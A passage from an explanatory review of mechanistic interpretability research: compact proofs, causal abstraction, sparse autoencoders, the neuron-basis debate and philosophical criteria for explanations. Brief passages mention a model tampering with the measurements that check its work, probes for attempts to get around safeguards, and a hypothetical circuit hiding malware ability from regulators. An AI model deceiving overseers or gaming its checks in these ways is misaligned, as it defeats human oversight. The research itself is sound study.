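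The trick in the fourth row gives a tighter lower bound on a sum. A proof can bound a sum by assuming the lowest value for each part separately, but those lowest values may never occur together. The researchers knew from their explanation that some parts of the network hardly vary between certain cases. Using this fact doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Some proofs replace the attention calculation with its single strongest pattern, which fits some of the 151 networks better than others. The guarantee tended to be higher where the fit was closer, but the relationship was loose. In the proof strategy that showed it most clearly, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

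The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues called structureless noise. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and simplifying their product causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors in the real network mostly don't combine this way, but there may be no short explanation of why. Larger networks have many more steps over which such errors could grow. Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might settle for arguments about typical cases instead of the worst case. They also noted that their proofs had not led to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

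### Many explanations for one network

All three tests can show that an explanation fits, but another explanation may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such alternatives in networks so small that they could list every candidate.

One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, then whether only the second is, and accept either. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

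Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR perfectly. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and both reached an accuracy of 1. Each algorithm also fitted perfectly in more than one place in the network. The researchers then reversed the order: they searched for circuits first and then interpreted them. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

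Explanations can differ harmlessly if they answer different questions or describe a network at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour that met the same criteria. Some of the remaining differences may reflect the network itself, which can carry out the same step in two places, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Explanations that propose different algorithms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer. But rival explanations are unusually easy to find for this network, because XOR has only four possible inputs and so allows very few swaps that could tell two algorithms apart.

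Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could stop asking for a single right explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network. They could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. (A later argument treats the problem as one of statistics.)

### Unrestricted mappings

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables creates a more general problem for causal abstraction.

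The addition network shows how this can happen. Suppose it keeps x, y and z separate and adds all three in its last step, so it never computes x + y alone. A mapping can still rewrite the activation for the input (1, 2, 3) as x + y = 3, y = 2, z = 3. Replacing x + y with 9, its value on the other input, and translating back gives x = 7, y = 2, z = 3. The last step adds these up to 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A linear mapping is enough in this example because x + y is a linear function of x and y.

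Sutter and colleagues proved that if any kind of mapping is allowed, a network can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves the task. The proof depends mainly on two conditions. Every layer must preserve enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and for every possible output, each layer must have an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and set a new activation that makes the network give the required answer.

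The remaining conditions are milder. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for today's networks, although they mention exceptions. The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so they also tried to train one.

They used indirect object identification again, with language models from the Pythia family. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four models, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. With a complicated mapping, they could align the algorithm with models of all sizes, and the accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights. A model with random weights cannot identify indirect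 objects, so the mapping must have supplied the solution. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Using linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues found, as Geiger's group had, that the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. The difference disappeared when they used non-linear mappings. A researcher who used only linear mappings might have concluded that the third layer no longer holds the variables, when it may only hold them in another form.

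Training sometimes failed. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping, apparently because even the non-linear mapping was too small.

### How far the objection reaches

The theorem does not undermine the usual form of causal abstraction, because that form restricts the mapping. Geiger and colleagues first matched variables to particular groups of neurons and later allowed linear mappings. On the largest Pythia model, linear mappings scored nearly perfectly only towards the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively encouraging but could not give a formal reason for preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests they too can partly learn the task.

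Allowing only linear mappings may cause researchers to miss information stored in non-linear form, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information this way. But if any mapping is allowed, researchers may find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which mappings to allow. They compare the problem to the earlier debate about probes, in which researchers also never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

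Testing a mapping on unfamiliar inputs helps somewhat. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping had low accuracy when they trained and tested it on different names, so it had evidently not learned a general rule for names. It did work on new sentences containing names it had seen, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem. Comparing results with those from random networks also helps. Geiger and colleagues had themselves found above-chance scores on such networks, and in 2024 Arora and colleagues had applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction.

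Defenders of causal abstraction had already answered some earlier criticisms. Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching only part of an activation can create an "interpretability illusion", and Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Geiger was an author of both the reply and the conference version of the warning, so the two sides overlapped. Sutter and colleagues cite this reply and another by Jørgensen and colleagues, but neither reply concerns their own theorem. They also thank Geiger and Christopher Potts, another of the method's developers, for comments on their paper.

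### Use of the three tests by 2026

None of the three tests had become a general standard by August 2024. That month, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, described most evaluations in interpretability as ad hoc and without shared theoretical foundations.

Causal abstraction has since had the clearest influence. The MIB benchmark's track for variables is based on interchange interventions, as was the corresponding part of the 2025 shared task. Researchers also still draw on the theory. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (September 2026), for example, cites four papers by Geiger and colleagues. But researchers can cite the theory without running the test, and many use activation patching without first stating a complete algorithm.

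Fewer researchers have taken up compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, and cites two further papers that use them. Gross and colleagues demonstrated the method only on very small networks with a single exact task, and accumulating errors make it hard to extend.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, later wrote that there hadn't been much follow-up because the method is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used causal scrubbing with some success on many toy models, including networks that do modular arithmetic, but agreed that low scores had discouraged wider use.

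Shlegeris considered the low scores the main result, and they helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model, and argued that researchers who want to use a model's internals should test their methods on practical tasks instead. One such task is detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

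## What counts as a feature: sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Anyone who wants to ablate, swap or describe part of a network first has to decide what the parts are. Attention heads were a convenient choice for the indirect object circuit, but the choice was harder for the blocks of neurons that hold most of a language model's weights. Olah and colleagues had started with single neurons and soon found polysemantic ones, such as one that responded to both cats and cars. By 2023 many researchers had given up on neurons as the unit of analysis. In the paper that made sparse autoencoders popular, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and set out to extract features instead.

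### Four meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" already had more than one meaning. In casual use, a feature is a human concept that the network represents, such as "cat" or "past tense". Olah and colleagues identified features with directions, or weighted sums of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues objected that a definition based on human concepts would exclude anything a network had discovered that people don't yet understand. They preferred to define a feature as any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. After 2023, many papers used the word for whatever a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found. More careful authors call an SAE's outputs "latents", which leaves open whether they are features in any other sense.

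These definitions can give different counts for the same activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. Someone who counts human concepts could find seven features, or a single one called "day of the week". The circle needs two directions, and neither means much alone. SAEs gave separate latents for particular days, and the researchers found the circle only by grouping related latents. Nobody knows how a large enough network would represent the days, because nobody can tell when a network is large enough. In two bigger models, moving the activation around the circle changed the answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so those models evidently compute with the circle, which a list of seven separate latents would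 not show.

Researchers also tended to merge the claim that networks store features as directions with the claim that people can understand those features. In a comment under the forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author called the claims logically independent. A network might work mostly with directions that mean nothing to people, or with understandable features stored in some more complicated format.

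### How a sparse autoencoder works

The case for SAEs rested on superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. Reading off either of the other features gives −0.5 instead of 0, but setting negative values to zero corrects this. When the first two features are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation also depends on all three features, so the neuron looks polysemantic.

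A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however, and the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular and there are enough neurons for all of them, but the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. If one neuron computes the sum of two features and another computes their difference, both neurons respond to both features even though the features are perpendicular.

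An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to separate the directions again. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f holds the latents and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W₂ is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is, plus a constant. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

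loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity in the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W₂, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The SAE's training loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers train the SAE first and then look at the texts on which each latent is most active. Anthropic's team started with a one-layer model that had 512 neurons, training SAEs with up to 131,072 latents. In 2024 it trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held that latent at a very high value, the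 model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

To compare SAEs, researchers settled on two numbers. Sparsity, which they write as L0, is the average number of latents active on each token. For reconstruction, they measured the error in x̂, or put x̂ back into the model in place of x and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The usual score was

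share recovered = (loss with x removed − loss with x̂) / (loss with x removed − normal loss)

Redwood had scored causal scrubbing the same way, but with a different baseline. If a model's normal loss is 3.0, replacing x with x̂ raises it to 3.2, and replacing x with zeros raises it to 10, then the SAE has recovered 6.8 of the 7 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 97%.

That sounds nearly perfect, mainly because removing the activations altogether does so much damage. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested instead estimating how much less compute it would have taken to train an equally bad model. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at one layer usually made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. Leo Gao, who had led the training of an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, largely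 agreed and wrote that the usual score "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind was also training SAEs, thought researchers didn't know how to evaluate the quality of SAEs.

Researchers did know how to improve SAEs' scores on reconstruction and sparsity. Using more latents on each token improves reconstruction but worsens sparsity, so a new design counted as progress if it reconstructed better at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active latents. Google DeepMind introduced designs with adjustable thresholds and in 2024 released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so that researchers without the computing power to train their own could study them.

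An SAE design can do better on both reconstruction and sparsity while describing the network less accurately. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for words that begin with S and t for the word "short", and that its activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE that has learned s and t uses two latents with a value of 1 each, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE that has learned s and the merged direction (s + t)/√2 needs only one latent, with a value of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the merged direction. The "begins with S" latent then does not activate on "short", and someone using it as a detector would miss the word.

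Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this in real SAEs and called it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The sparsity penalty itself encourages absorption, so a larger dictionary doesn't remove the incentive.

### Random networks and random seeds

Even an SAE that avoids absorption might describe the text rather than the network, because patterns in words and topics affect the activations whether or not the network has learned anything. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE in 2023 on a version of their small model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers found no convincing interpretation for the rest. But they judged the latents by eye, and the comparison did not become a routine test.

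Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, repeated the comparison with automatic scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with weights randomised in several ways. One language model described each latent from examples, and another used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. In many settings, the descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and reconstruction scores were also similar.

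This applies Adebayo and colleagues' parameter test to a new method, but the failure was mainly in the scoring. A latent that fires only on the word "nature" is easy to describe and predict, and a random network can produce one because the network's activations still depend on the input token. Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained networks were often more abstract, in that they responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. An SAE on a trained network may therefore have found what the network learned, but its average interpretability score is not evidence that it did.

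In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in another. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart. The older design, with the penalty described above, was more stable across initializations than the design that keeps the k most active latents, though that design scored better on sparsity and reconstruction.

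Two SAEs could differ partly because each finds a different selection of real features, if the model has millions of them and each dictionary has room for only 131,000. In that case, neither SAE provides a complete list. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the features the model truly uses.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

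In early 2025, other researchers asked whether SAEs were useful, regardless of what they had found. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of eight designs on eight measures, including absorption, how well single latents detect known concepts, and whether removing latents could make a model forget something. SAEs with better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, in which a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself before larger groups add detail. It did slightly worse than its rivals on sparsity and reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts apart, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

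*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, including Geiger and the Stanford professor Christopher Potts, 2025) compared SAEs with methods that don't use them. It tested 500 concepts taken from descriptions of latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs, which should have favoured SAEs. In one task, each method had to detect text containing a concept, with 0.5 as the chance score. In the other, it had to make Gemma 2 bring the concept into its answers. A language model graded these answers from 0 to 2, and to score highly they also had to be fluent and follow the user's instruction.

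| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| A single direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest two different problems. For detection, a good latent often existed but the description pointed to the wrong one, so using labelled examples instead nearly closed the gap. Labelled examples did not help with steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered an explanation: the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. Selecting latents for their effect on the output made steering two to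 three times as good. This result means that many latents can still be used for steering, but also that an accurate description of what activates a latent can contain little information about what the latent does.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs would help with a task that matters for safety. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of request, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on these. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe that could use about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team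 suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, and new ones trained on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The comparison had mattered to the team because SAE probes seemed to have a natural advantage. If latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training examples, and so work better on new ones. Instead, the SAE probes did worse on new examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes did not consistently improve on simpler classifiers across 113 datasets, even with few examples or unreliable labels. The Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research, a first step in the wider change of strategy that Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.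 In MIB, too, SAE features had done no better than individual numbers from the activation.

Potts was harsher in *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap verse on a Stanford website. The verse mocks SAEs as more art than science to train. Its notes repeat the AxBench result and the general criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

### The case for discovery

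All these comparisons begin with a concept that has already been named. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of harmful intent, and someone who has them has little reason to use an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that this explains most of the disappointing results, and that SAEs are valuable when nobody knows what to look for. A researcher might train one on numerical representations of news headlines, find the latents that best predict which headlines people click on, and use them to form hypotheses to test.

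For that purpose it hardly matters whether two SAEs find the same latents, because the hypothesis concerns headlines and readers, and new data can confirm or refute it. The defence is weaker if the aim is to explain a network. A latent may suggest what to look at, but the researcher still needs other evidence that the network uses it, such as an ablation or a swap. Missing latents are also a problem, because an investigator who searches 34 million latents for signs of a dangerous goal and finds none can't tell whether the model has no such goal or the dictionary just has no latent for it.

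### Cammarata's essay

If SAEs are unreliable, the main reason to use them is the belief that neurons are worse. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In" and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that persuaded them to abandon neurons.

Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to be superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature in an odd combination of neurons from which a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit they had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

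The last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron had seemed interpretable, was another reason for pessimism. Cammarata blames design faults in the network and weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have packed unrelated things together for lack of room.

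For language models, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since neurons in these models can take large negative values as well as positive ones.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Much of what remains seems to him to have grown from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic.

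In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, the tools and the criterion have all changed since then. The OpenAI project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activity, while Cammarata now asks whether the things that activate it belong together. He acknowledges that the share of neurons that count as interpretable depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

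### Goodfire's measurements

In November, the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reported firmer numbers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, and it had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

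Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When that model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

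The 95% score is the weakest of these results. It resembles the scores that failed to distinguish trained from random networks in Heap and colleagues' study, and random text is easy to rule out because hardly any of it is about Colorado. The simulation is much better evidence, because a vague description would not put the right value at the right word and so would not restore the model's performance. But the simulation covers only strong activations, which are also the ones Goodfire can describe best.

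Other researchers had been moving in the same direction. In November 2025, Transluce had shown that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful, partly by using the neurons' own activations where earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole block. Two weeks after Goodfire's paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but its only effect is to add "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

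In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than such classifiers, but neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training.

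### Objections to the return

The essay spread far beyond the field, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others thought it claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's report on the controversy, gives three of the objections. Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

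Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a describable job, while Hilton's figure is for how much of a model's operation anyone can explain. A list of jobs doesn't explain how the neurons produce an answer together. For example, seven neurons clearly labeled as the days of the week would not reveal that a model does arithmetic by moving around a circle.

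*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's ablation test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's account. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to 20.5 in Gemma 3.

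Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also depends on which neurons one counts. Its researchers left untouched one block of neurons that is active on every token. If that block is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all of the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is not yet known whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

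testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the measurements but went back to the reasons Elhage and colleagues had given in 2021 for reverse engineering language models, which were to explain unexpected behaviour and perhaps to anticipate it. For those purposes a description that works on typical text is not enough. The "John" neuron would have passed for a Bible neuron in any collection of text without passwords. And a 2.9% rise in loss is an average over the test data, so it could conceal a large failure on the rare inputs that matter most for safety.

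### Agreement on a weak measure

Researchers disagreed about features throughout this period, but that only partly explains what went wrong with SAEs. Between 2023 and early 2025, they also agreed unusually well on scoring SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction. Neither measure requires a definition of a feature, so researchers who meant different things by the word could compare results. For the same reason, researchers couldn't tell from the scores whether an SAE had found features in anyone's sense. New designs kept scoring better, and until SAEBench there was little evidence that the improvement was mostly in the scores.

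A shared definition might not have prevented this. Even if everyone had accepted Elhage and colleagues' definition, they would still have needed a way to test it, and nobody can check which properties would get their own neurons in an imaginary larger network. A shared control would have been more useful. Anthropic had compared its SAE with a random network in the first year, and NLP researchers had been using control tasks for probes since 2019. If papers on new SAE designs had reported such a comparison beside the two standard numbers, researchers would probably have found Heap and colleagues' result sooner.

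The common scores helped by encouraging laboratories to release large sets of comparable SAEs, which the critics of 2025 relied on for their tests. SAEs went from wide adoption to well-documented doubts in about two years, whereas the argument over whether attention is an explanation never reached a comparable result.

The argument over neurons could now focus on the share of neurons that have "one main job", much as the argument over sparse autoencoders focused on sparsity and reconstruction. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next, but will first have to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata doesn't think a single score for cleanliness is important and had cut it from a draft, but he put it back because early readers felt lost without a number.

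## General criteria proposed from philosophy and statistics, 2024 to 2026

Deciding whether a neuron has "one main job" is a small case of the general problem of how to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* begins with two research groups that explained how a network performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but the proposed mechanisms contradict each other. Without shared criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. From 2024, several groups proposed criteria for all of mechanistic interpretability, drawing on philosophy, statistics or experience in the field.

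### "Open Problems" as a joint statement

The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues is the closest thing to a joint statement. Its authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Goodfire and universities such as MIT and Northeastern. However, Apollo Research produced it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and the review includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect any individual author's views.

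Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They thought researchers had too often skipped the third step and presented hypotheses as conclusions. They listed six kinds of test:

- predicting a component's activations, or the effect of changing them
- predicting unusual failures
- building a replacement part by hand
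- trying the method on a network whose workings are already known
- using the explanation for a practical goal
- achieving that goal as well as competing methods do

They consider the last test the most demanding, because a researcher who only has to show that a method is useful can choose tasks that suit it. They don't say how many tests an explanation has to pass, but they do say that if two methods describe the same component differently, the original hypothesis is refuted. This rule is strict, because several explanations can fit the same network equally well.

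### Explaining a system as a whole

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argued that an explanation should describe a system's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together to produce its behaviour. They contrasted this with the usual practice of choosing an explanation method to suit each user and situation. For example, LIME can help someone choose between two classifiers, but it doesn't show how either would respond to something new.

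Their example was CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, a mistake that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. A saliency map could have shown that the label was important, but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

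Kästner and Crook use the study of curve detectors by Olah's team as their model of good practice. The team traced the circuit through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and checked that its neurons respond to curves of any colour. The team also built a copy of the circuit by hand, which Kästner and Crook call a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. But the circuit belongs to the early layers of one image classifier, so the study is still far from the account of a whole system that they want.

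### Three problems for philosophers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also wanted explanations to describe mechanisms, but doubted that a network has a single correct description. They used three open problems to make their case.

One question is how to divide a network into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find one broad latent or several narrower ones, depending on the researcher's choices. Researchers often treat this splitting as a fault because they assume there is one true set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would likewise choose a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network, and the best choice may depend on the purpose.

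The second problem is the word "feature", which can mean a part of the network or a property of the input. Philosophers call the part that carries information the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The distinction is useful in the argument over neurons because people could agree on one and not the other. Cammarata's claim that neurons are good units of analysis is about vehicles, while whether the "John" neuron represents a Gospel writer, a password program or just a name is a question about content.

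The third problem is detecting deception. Philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing a false belief, so a model that writes fiction or makes an honest mistake is not deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another suppresses people's home addresses, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A detector might flag all three, but only the first clearly should be removed. Under their approach, a probe finding a mismatch between a model's output and its internal information would not be enough to call the model deceptive.

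### Explanatory virtues

By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that has learned to generalise already contains a single correct explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs. They consider a researcher's account faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching only the output, which is what Wang and colleagues measured, is not enough.

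Under one proposal, an explanation is mechanistic only if it concerns the model itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, traces a continuous causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Sorting activations into clusters does not qualify because it gives no causal chain. A probe by itself would fail for the same reason.

Several explanations may still qualify. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list "virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, the ability to connect different observations, and the use of general laws. They take another from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score this as

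hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is how probable explanation E makes the observations and k(E) is how complex it is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score.

Suppose the explanation that a neuron responds to Colorado fits the data with a log-probability of −20 and has a complexity of 10, for a score of −30. Adding "and tornadoes" raises the log-probability to −12 and the complexity to 16. The score rises to −28, so the addition is justified. Adding an exception to cover one stray activation might raise the log-probability only to −11 and the complexity to 22. The score would then fall to −33, so the exception should be left out.

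The result depends on how one measures complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually count active latents. But picking out one latent from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one from a million takes about 20. Measured in bits, 15 active latents from a dictionary of 1,000 (150 bits) are simpler than 10 from a dictionary of a million (200 bits). Ayonrinde had helped develop a version of sparse autoencoders that minimises description length instead of the number of active latents. This discouraged unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

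Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated compact proofs, which Jaburi has also worked on, the highest of four methods. They judged that the other three (clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits) did little to connect explanations or derive general laws. They compared listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

### The dead salmon

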